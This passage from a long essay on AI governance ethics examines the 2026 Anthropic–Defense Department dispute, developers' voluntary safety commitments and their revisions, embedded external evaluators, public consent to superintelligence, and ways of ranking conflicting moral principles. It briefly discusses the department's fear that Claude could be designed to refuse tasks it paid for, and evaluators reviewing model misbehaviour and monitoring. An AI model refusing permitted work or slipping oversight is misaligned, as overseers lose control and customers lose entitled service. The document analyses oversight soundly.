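Suppliers have less liberty to refuse people who rely on them. Pettit counts it as interference when a pharmacist will sell an urgently needed medicine only at an extortionate price, because this leaves the customer worse off than she could normally expect to be. Many legal systems forbid a water company from cutting off a town out of dislike for its mayor.

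AI models can become hard to do without. Suppose a hospital has built its emergency triage around one model, and the developer withdraws it overnight. The developer is only declining to sell, but patients may die. How much this limits the developer's freedom to stop selling depends on whether the hospital can get a substitute, how long switching would take and what the developer had promised. In most cases the developer could still stop selling, but would owe the hospital notice and help with switching.

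The problem is more acute in war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for a Ukrainian attack. He said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Ukrainian voters had no way to overrule his decision, whether or not it was right.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

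In 2026 a frontier developer and its own government fought over the same issue. Much of what outsiders know about their talks comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which lists the facts neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. Despite the prohibitions, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company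 a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" comply. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

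On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the heaviest users. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. In early March his department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the department normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

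Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She also held that the department was free to choose another supplier.

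In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department thought it had paid for. The majority held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not its motives, though it didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in military hands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's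 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

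### Who should limit military use

The department's argument from democracy is serious. Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. Under "all lawful uses", Congress and the courts set the limits, whereas a supplier's terms let a private company set some of them. If every major AI company added its own limits, soldiers would fight under rules that no elected official had written.

Michael also feared that the company would interfere in operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Nobody would want to make that call during a missile attack. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. On CNBC in November, Michael complained that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development.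 Those limits are much broader than the two in the court record.

Anthropic's Amodei told the department that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". American agencies can, for instance, buy location records from commercial data brokers. Turning those records into profiles of millions of people once took more analysts than any agency had, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. An AI model could remove that limit without anyone breaking the law. Anthropic also made a narrower claim about weapons, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision. As Claude's developer, Anthropic is well placed to know how the model fails.

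Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in October. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The department and Anthropic were mostly fighting over who sets the limits. The department's spokesman had said in February that it wanted neither of the two uses and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the limits would hardly have restricted the department, and Anthropic would have given up little by dropping them.

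The argument from democracy shows that public officials should decide what the military does, but not that a particular company must help. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions does not abolish the death penalty. But if the law is out of date, a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a new law, because it binds only that supplier's customers and the supplier can rewrite it without a vote.

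How much the military depended on Claude also matters. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, so cutting off service at once could have endangered lives. Anthropic didn't do that, and the department had other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October. Anthropic's refusal therefore looks more like the locksmith's than the pharmacist's, though it would have been harder to defend if Claude had been irreplaceable.

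### Giving outsiders the power to refuse

Most decisions about frontier models never reach a court. The developers' own voluntary commitments govern them, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades those commitments poorly. The paper assesses six ways of governing AI against six criteria from political theory, using one question per criterion and grading each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. These are the grades for three of the six.

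| Criterion | Voluntary commitments | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: acceptable public reasons | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Accountability: someone can demand answers and impose consequences | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop a system | Strained | Failing | Adequate |
| Non-domination: affected people can contest decisions | Failing | Strained | Strained |
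| Subsidiarity: decisions at the lowest level that works | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: no single failure is fatal | Failing | Strained | Adequate |

Rost did all the grading alone, using his own framework, and calls the patterns hypotheses for other raters to test. With only six cases, he can't tell whether oversight fails because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. On legitimacy, he asks whether developers give the public acceptable reasons, but he bases the failing grade largely on the lack of democratic authorisation, which even excellent reasons wouldn't supply. His grade for non-domination is better supported, because people outside a company can't control a promise that the company can change on its own.

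*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) puts three questions to every company that builds or uses frontier AI. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, though a company may honestly answer that it has not yet stopped anything.

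Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to begin by publishing their answers, which would not slow any of them down. A contract would then give an outside supervisor the power to stop a system, and eventually a law would make the arrangement permanent. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as the cord any Toyota worker can pull to halt the production line, and found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. That is encouraging, but they examined only safeguards that lasted, so we can't tell from their list how often such first steps led nowhere.

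Publication makes a company easier to hold to account, but it doesn't end domination in Pettit's sense, just as a slave who learns his master's name is still under his master's power. A contract that appoints a supervisor is better, provided the company can't dismiss the supervisor as soon as they disagree. Someone other than the company should choose the supervisor, and the contract should last longer than any decision it covers.

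An outsider with a veto can abuse it too. Lin concluded that officials had used a national security power to punish a critic. The Washington court upheld a similar measure, but the risk is still clear. Whoever can block a model should have to give reasons, meet a deadline and face an appeal. The deadline matters most when a model would help defenders, because a supervisor can then cause harm by doing nothing.

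### Public consent to superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser.

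The Statement's demand for public buy-in treats legitimacy as a separate requirement from safety. Even if every expert thought superintelligence safe, people might not want to live in a world where machines do most of the thinking, and they could refuse it. This requirement also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would need evidence of public consent before building, whereas at present they can continue until someone stops them.

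The 100,000 signatures don't show what the public thinks, since they represent only about one in 80,000 people worldwide. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. These results undermine any claim that Americans have already agreed to the development of superhuman AI. But waiting "until it is proven safe" is easy to support in a survey, and someone with a fatal disease might answer differently if asked how long to wait for a cure.

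Buy-in can't mean that everybody agrees, because requiring that would lead to the stalemate Hansson warned of. Better evidence would come from a process in which people hear the case on both sides, can say no, and see their answer change what happens. Ireland did something like this with abortion. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard experts and advocates over several months and recommended a change. Voters approved it in a 2018 referendum by 66% to 34%. In 2023, Anthropic ran a smaller exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. They could influence how the model behaved, but nobody asked them whether to build it.

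A vote in one country would still leave out most of the people at risk, since American voters, for example, can't consent on behalf of Kenyans. For a danger that reaches everyone, the best available evidence of consent would probably be laws passed after open debate in many countries and a treaty, all with a fixed date for reconsideration. That would take years, and some governments don't let their people refuse. A developer that can't obtain such consent can at least avoid claiming to have it.

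### Who may decide about the hacking model

The developer in the test case needs nobody's permission to withhold its model or pause the successor. Neither choice lets it govern anyone else, and no customer depends on the model yet. General release is different because the developer would be deciding how much danger every hospital and bank must accept. No public body has given it that authority, and its confidence in the safeguards is no substitute. A staged release is acceptable if someone outside the company can stop the next stage. If customers come to rely on the model, the developer should give them fair notice before withdrawing it.

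The developer may equip defenders who accept its help. But for six months only the developer can choose who gets that help. That power is close to a public function, so the developer should publish its criteria and let those it turns down appeal to an outside body. If a government wants to use the model for attacks, the developer may refuse or sell it with limits stated before the sale. The developer may lobby for export controls, but it may not break into its rivals' computers.

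Training the successor requires the most authority because it could expose everyone to a greater danger. On this principle, the pause should last until an outside body with the power to refuse approves the training run. Neither a six-month lead nor a good record entitles the developer to approve its own run.

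## Published safety commitments and whether they bind

No outside body can yet refuse permission for a training run, so the public mostly has to rely on developers' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists the dangers they test for and the safeguards they intend to use. These commitments are voluntary. The companies can rewrite them, and no regulator can enforce them as such. Whether they bind morally depends first on what kind of statement the company made.

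### Promises, policies and predictions

A company can make a promise ("We will not release this model without safeguards"), describe its present policy ("We test every model before release") or make a prediction ("We expect our safeguards to hold"). People who receive a promise may plan around it, and they have grounds for complaint if the company breaks it. People who are told of a policy may rely on it until they hear that it has changed, and the company owes them reasonable notice of the change. When a company makes a prediction, it owes people only an honest and informed judgment.

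Scanlon explains in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) why warning people that you will break a promise doesn't release you from it. Anyone who leads others to expect something must take reasonable steps to protect them from loss, and a timely warning is often enough. But someone who deliberately gives people an assurance they wanted must do what he said, unless they release him or he has a special justification. A builder who promised to mend a roof before winter can't get out of it by phoning in October to say he has changed his mind.

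The public can't release a company from its promise in this way, and most people have never heard of the promise. People who acted on it have the strongest claim, such as engineers who chose an employer for its safety policy or legislators who saw less need for a law. Anthropic can't easily deny that such people exist, because Amodei's recruitment method depends on candidates who join for the company's safety practices.

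Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains promises, predictions and goals. Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It predicts, but does not guarantee, that its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons will remain adequate. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress on them.

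Anthropic calls the whole policy a living document. The board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish the new text as late as the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. A right to revise is reasonable for details such as how often to run a test. If that right also lets the company drop a safeguard whenever it becomes expensive, the company has only described its present intentions and shouldn't call them commitments.

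### When changed circumstances are an excuse

In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall from a booking because the hall had burned down. Nobody was at fault, and the contract assumed that the hall would exist. Finding a better-paying tenant would not have excused the owners, since a booking is partly meant to prevent that.

Competition is a poor excuse for dropping a safety promise. A promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most when a rival is about to release one, and anyone who makes it knows that this could happen. In 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Google could have foreseen both when it made the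 pledge.

A company has a better excuse for breaking a promise if keeping it would now harm the people it was meant to protect. Even then, the company should admit the breach, explain it to those who relied on the promise, and do the closest thing to what it promised that it still can.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to wait. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

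Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint doesn't determine the total risk. If Anthropic paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could do less safety research. It therefore separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of a demanding security standard for model weights that moved from the requirements to the recommendations. The analysis also notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

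Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rule. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, believes such specific commitments were a mistake from the start. He may be right, but people who make an unwise promise still owe something to those who believed them.

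The harm Anthropic feared would be a good excuse only if it had happened, and the company writes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Its October 2024 policy had already provided for that situation by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The new text frees Anthropic from the general duty to wait even if no rival has done anything.

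If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other companies already create, it must still compare its safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to seek regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the report themselves, but in this case the board and the Trust must both approve it, which is a real check, though an internal one.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The clause doesn't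 define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one.

The clause may soon matter, because Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though no current model had done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It was also considering another revision of the policy, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic could have paused by choice, so the pause alone doesn't show that the promise binds it.

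### If a rival goes ahead without safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

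The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The company argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. It presents these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its filter stops half of all dangerous requests while OpenAI's stops 95%. Under its clause, OpenAI could weaken its filter, but not to the rival's 50%, and it would have to say so publicly. DeepMind's text sets no such limit. Anthropic's policy is the strictest in this case, because the company says it will maintain or improve its protections against such weapons regardless of what others do. For a model that could automate AI research, however, Anthropic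 says it can't guarantee a level of safety on its own.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks if several companies use it. If five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, they may together add as much as ten. Yet each may call its own share too small to matter, like Glover's bandits. A limit on the combined risk would prevent this, but no company can apply one alone.

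### Promises made to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below that level.

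The Seoul pledge makes no exception for cases where a rival is reckless, so it is hard to reconcile with what the three companies have since written. They can answer that each company sets its own level of intolerable risk. But a company that raises that level because a rival has been careless defeats most of the pledge's purpose, even if it keeps to the wording. Companies did better at meeting the duty to publish. By the Paris summit of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 had issued frameworks, according to Wildeford's list, and DeepMind had updated its own.

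President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that he would name someone to oversee it. An overseer without legal powers can embarrass a company that ignores the Accord, and a president can put pressure on it in other ways, but whether either happens depends on who is president and what that president wants.

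### How the law can reach a voluntary promise

A developer's published promise can have legal effects the developer didn't choose. Wildeford explains that when a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for hacking ability because they promised to, a developer that skips the test may find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

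The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has sued several for breaking their published privacy promises. This law works best against a company that secretly breaks a promise. A developer that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did, is much less likely to have deceived anyone.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer chooses what to put in its framework. Anthropic wrote one to comply with the statute, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation whose criticisms Mowshowitz reprints, calls the compliance framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If he is right,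 the framework a regulator can enforce does not bind Anthropic on internal use, which is one of the decisions the law leaves most open.

### How well companies have kept their word

The most systematic study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 on matters such as outside testing, the security of model weights and labels for AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight and applied it to what 16 signatories had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

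These scores measure what companies have disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say how would score zero. The result shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether 11 companies had kept their commitments, but it doesn't prove that the companies broke them.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly, using a panel of experts who review public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman systems. The index measures the quality of a company's practices, so a company that promised little and kept its promises would still do badly. The grades are useful, but the Institute is not a neutral auditor, since it also published the Statement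 on Superintelligence and, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), joined a public condemnation of Anthropic in November 2026.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) asks why an ethics team can exist formally but have little influence. He used public documents and press reports to compare whether ethics staff at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft could delay or change a product. He found that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited authority, and that competition reduced the time for review.

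Frimpong's study can't show that competition causes oversight to lose influence. He chose only companies that faced strong competition and had already had a public dispute over ethics or governance, so he had no comparison group. He coded the documents alone, assigned no scores and interviewed nobody. His main evidence about Google is the dismissal of the researchers Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present race. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counts the company as an example of the risk. The study is best read as a description of how oversight might lose influence, and researchers with access to internal records could test that description.

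In a 2024 review still posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported four minor failures to follow its first policy to the letter. One set of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and the company then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Eight days later it activated that standard for a new model. The risk may have been small, as Anthropic says of the 2024 lapses, but relaxing a requirement just before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's other commitments.

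The company has also met goals that it could have let slip. Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards nearly three months before the target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system was meant to match everything that participants in the company's bug bounty programme could find, and Anthropic itself judged that it did.

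Outside review makes a developer's safety claims more credible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff saw five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

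### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company as an employee. They could see whether a developer follows its own framework, which nobody can learn from the published text. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether companies follow safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

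Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture to assess it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, avoids that problem. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

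| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Materials and staff that each agreed project needs, without the company's internal chat |
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Four separate projects on model behaviour, training, monitoring and tests |
| Publication | No approval needed, with redactions in a few narrow categories | Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce may not publish results on models used only internally |

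METR's six researchers at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish on incidents as well as models and publicly explain why they disagree with a redaction. But METR is the only evaluator with this access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

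In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four organisations that OpenAI is embedding as evaluators, but says none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR, which had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm.

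Three safety researchers say that these terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance, since OpenAI recently dismissed them over how they shared information during an outside safety project, but the published terms support much of what they say. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase that fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, because the Accord is less specific and less demanding than what Altman promised, but meeting it doesn't fulfil his promise.

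### The hacking model under a published promise

Suppose the developer in the test case has promised not to release a dangerous model to the public until outside testers have tried and failed to get round its safeguards. General release is then wrong until the safeguards pass that test. The two rivals expected in six months don't excuse an earlier release, because the developer could foresee them when it made the promise and they have not yet released anything. The developer can release the model in stages to customers it has checked without breaking the promise, provided it doesn't avoid the test by calling the last stage something other than a public release.

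OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks would treat this model differently. OpenAI's covers hacking ability and requires safeguards before release, and its exception for reckless rivals wouldn't yet apply. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead might not apply, because a model can be very good at breaking into computers without being able to replace a research staff.

A developer that has promised to pause the successor must pause it for as long as it promised. If it hasn't made that promise, this principle doesn't require it to pause, help defenders, or withhold the model from everyone. A promise can't make it permissible to break into rivals' computers. The developer may lobby for export controls, but it should also support a law that would hold it to its own promises.

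The developer should promise only what it is prepared to do at the end of its six-month lead, when keeping the promise will be hardest. It could promise 90 days' notice before it weakens any safeguard, and give an outside evaluator a contractual right to publish if the developer breaks that promise.

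## Which principle gives way when they conflict

A developer that has promised to pause may learn that a careless rival is about to overtake it. Keeping the promise could then increase the total danger, but breaking it would wrong the people who relied on it. Philosophers have several methods for ranking moral principles in such cases, each with a serious weakness.

### Four methods of ranking

Lexical priority ranks principles strictly, so no amount of profit could justify breaking a safety rule ranked above it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that such rankings work poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the highest principle is never to release a model that helps someone commit mass murder. Nobody can be sure whether a model will, so the rule forbids every release if any chance of helping counts as a violation, and forbids none if only certainty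 counts.

The developer could instead set a limit, such as a 1% chance per model. But ten models with independent risks of 0.9% each would all be within that limit, although their combined risk is about 8.6%. A single yearly limit on everything the developer does would be better, though risks also add up from year to year.

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, explain that some deontologists treat these limits as absolute, while others let a catastrophe override them. The second group are called threshold deontologists. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a person may not torture an innocent man to save two lives but may to save a thousand. On one version of this view, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. A developer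 would then need a much stronger reason to break into a rival's computers than to give one month's notice of a policy change instead of three.

The main objection is that nobody can explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900. The threshold also has the odd result that, when a group in danger is one person short of it, putting one more person in danger would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save them all.

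The chance of extinction makes this difficulty much worse. If developers go by expected deaths, a plan that lowers that chance by one in 8 million counts as saving 1,000 lives, so almost any company could claim that almost any act meets the threshold. A usable threshold would require good evidence that the catastrophe is likely and that the act would prevent it, and someone other than the developer would have to judge that evidence.

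The British philosopher W. D. Ross preferred to weigh duties case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists his five basic duties, which are to keep promises, repair wrongs, return favours, do good and avoid harming people. Avoiding harm usually outweighs doing good, and a promise usually outweighs a slightly better result. If keeping a promise would give one person 100 units of good and breaking it would give another 101, Ross thinks one should keep it. But someone who has promised to meet a friend should miss the appointment to treat accident victims.

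John Rawls called views like Ross's "half a conception" because they don't explain how to weigh one principle against another. Ross's defenders can answer that Rawls's own lexical ranking would forbid a trivial violation of a basic right even if the violation greatly benefited the poorest people. Rawls's complaint is still serious when a company does the weighing, because a company can usually find weights that favour what it already wanted to do. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it can imagine periods when it would have to trade off some of the empowerment it wants AI to bring. It promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, which would let outsiders object to a change but not predict it.

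In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend hedging to people who don't know which moral theory is true, at least where the theories' values are comparable. Such a person multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose a developer is 70% confident that only results matter, in which case training the successor now is worth 10 more than pausing. The developer gives the other 30% to a theory on which training wrongs everyone it endangers, and scores that wrong at −50. The expected value of training relative to pausing is 7 − 15, or −8, so the developer should pause. If the developer scored the wrong at −20 instead, the total would be +1 and the developer should train.

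No common unit exists for deciding between −50 and −20. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest ways to standardise the scores or apply a voting rule to the theories, but these involve choices that other people can dispute. A theory with enormous stakes may also dominate the sum even if the developer thinks it is almost certainly false.

### Four orderings in the AI debate

People who argue about frontier AI seldom name a method for ranking principles, but many put one principle ahead of the rest. For comparison, their views can be sorted roughly into four groups. They don't use this grouping themselves, and most would add qualifications.

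Some put minimizing total risk first. Amodei comes close to this when he defends Anthropic by arguing that its existence makes AI less dangerous overall. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, which is a separate limit that doesn't depend on rivals. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that point arrives.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a similar aim but gives very different advice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without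 losing to it. He and Amodei could agree that total risk matters most and still disagree about pausing, because their forecasts differ.

Others would limit the risk a developer may impose, whatever its rivals do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes the company as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

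OpenAI's limits on AI capability could rise as safety techniques improve. The company would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which indicates ability rather than danger. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that OpenAI also wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI's own safety framework allows an exception when rivals are reckless. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a firmer limit. He would bar systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allow narrow tools and general systems no more capable than people.

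People who put public authority first care most about who decides. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI, though the company admitted it didn't yet know how to arrange this. Altman and Brockman still hold that laboratories alone shouldn't decide how far AI may surpass people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Campaigners from Encode Justice, a youth organisation, wrote in TIME that they would not defer to the "judgment or goodwill of CEOs". Lifland sees huge problems with letting governments block dangerous models, but he prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

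Putting published promises first has less support. Kant held that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, but Ross, who also gave promises great weight, thought a large enough benefit could override them. In the AI debate, the critics who condemned Anthropic for dropping its pledge to wait come closest to putting promises first, though they also worried about safety.

### Four conflicts

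Four invented conflicts show what difference the order makes:

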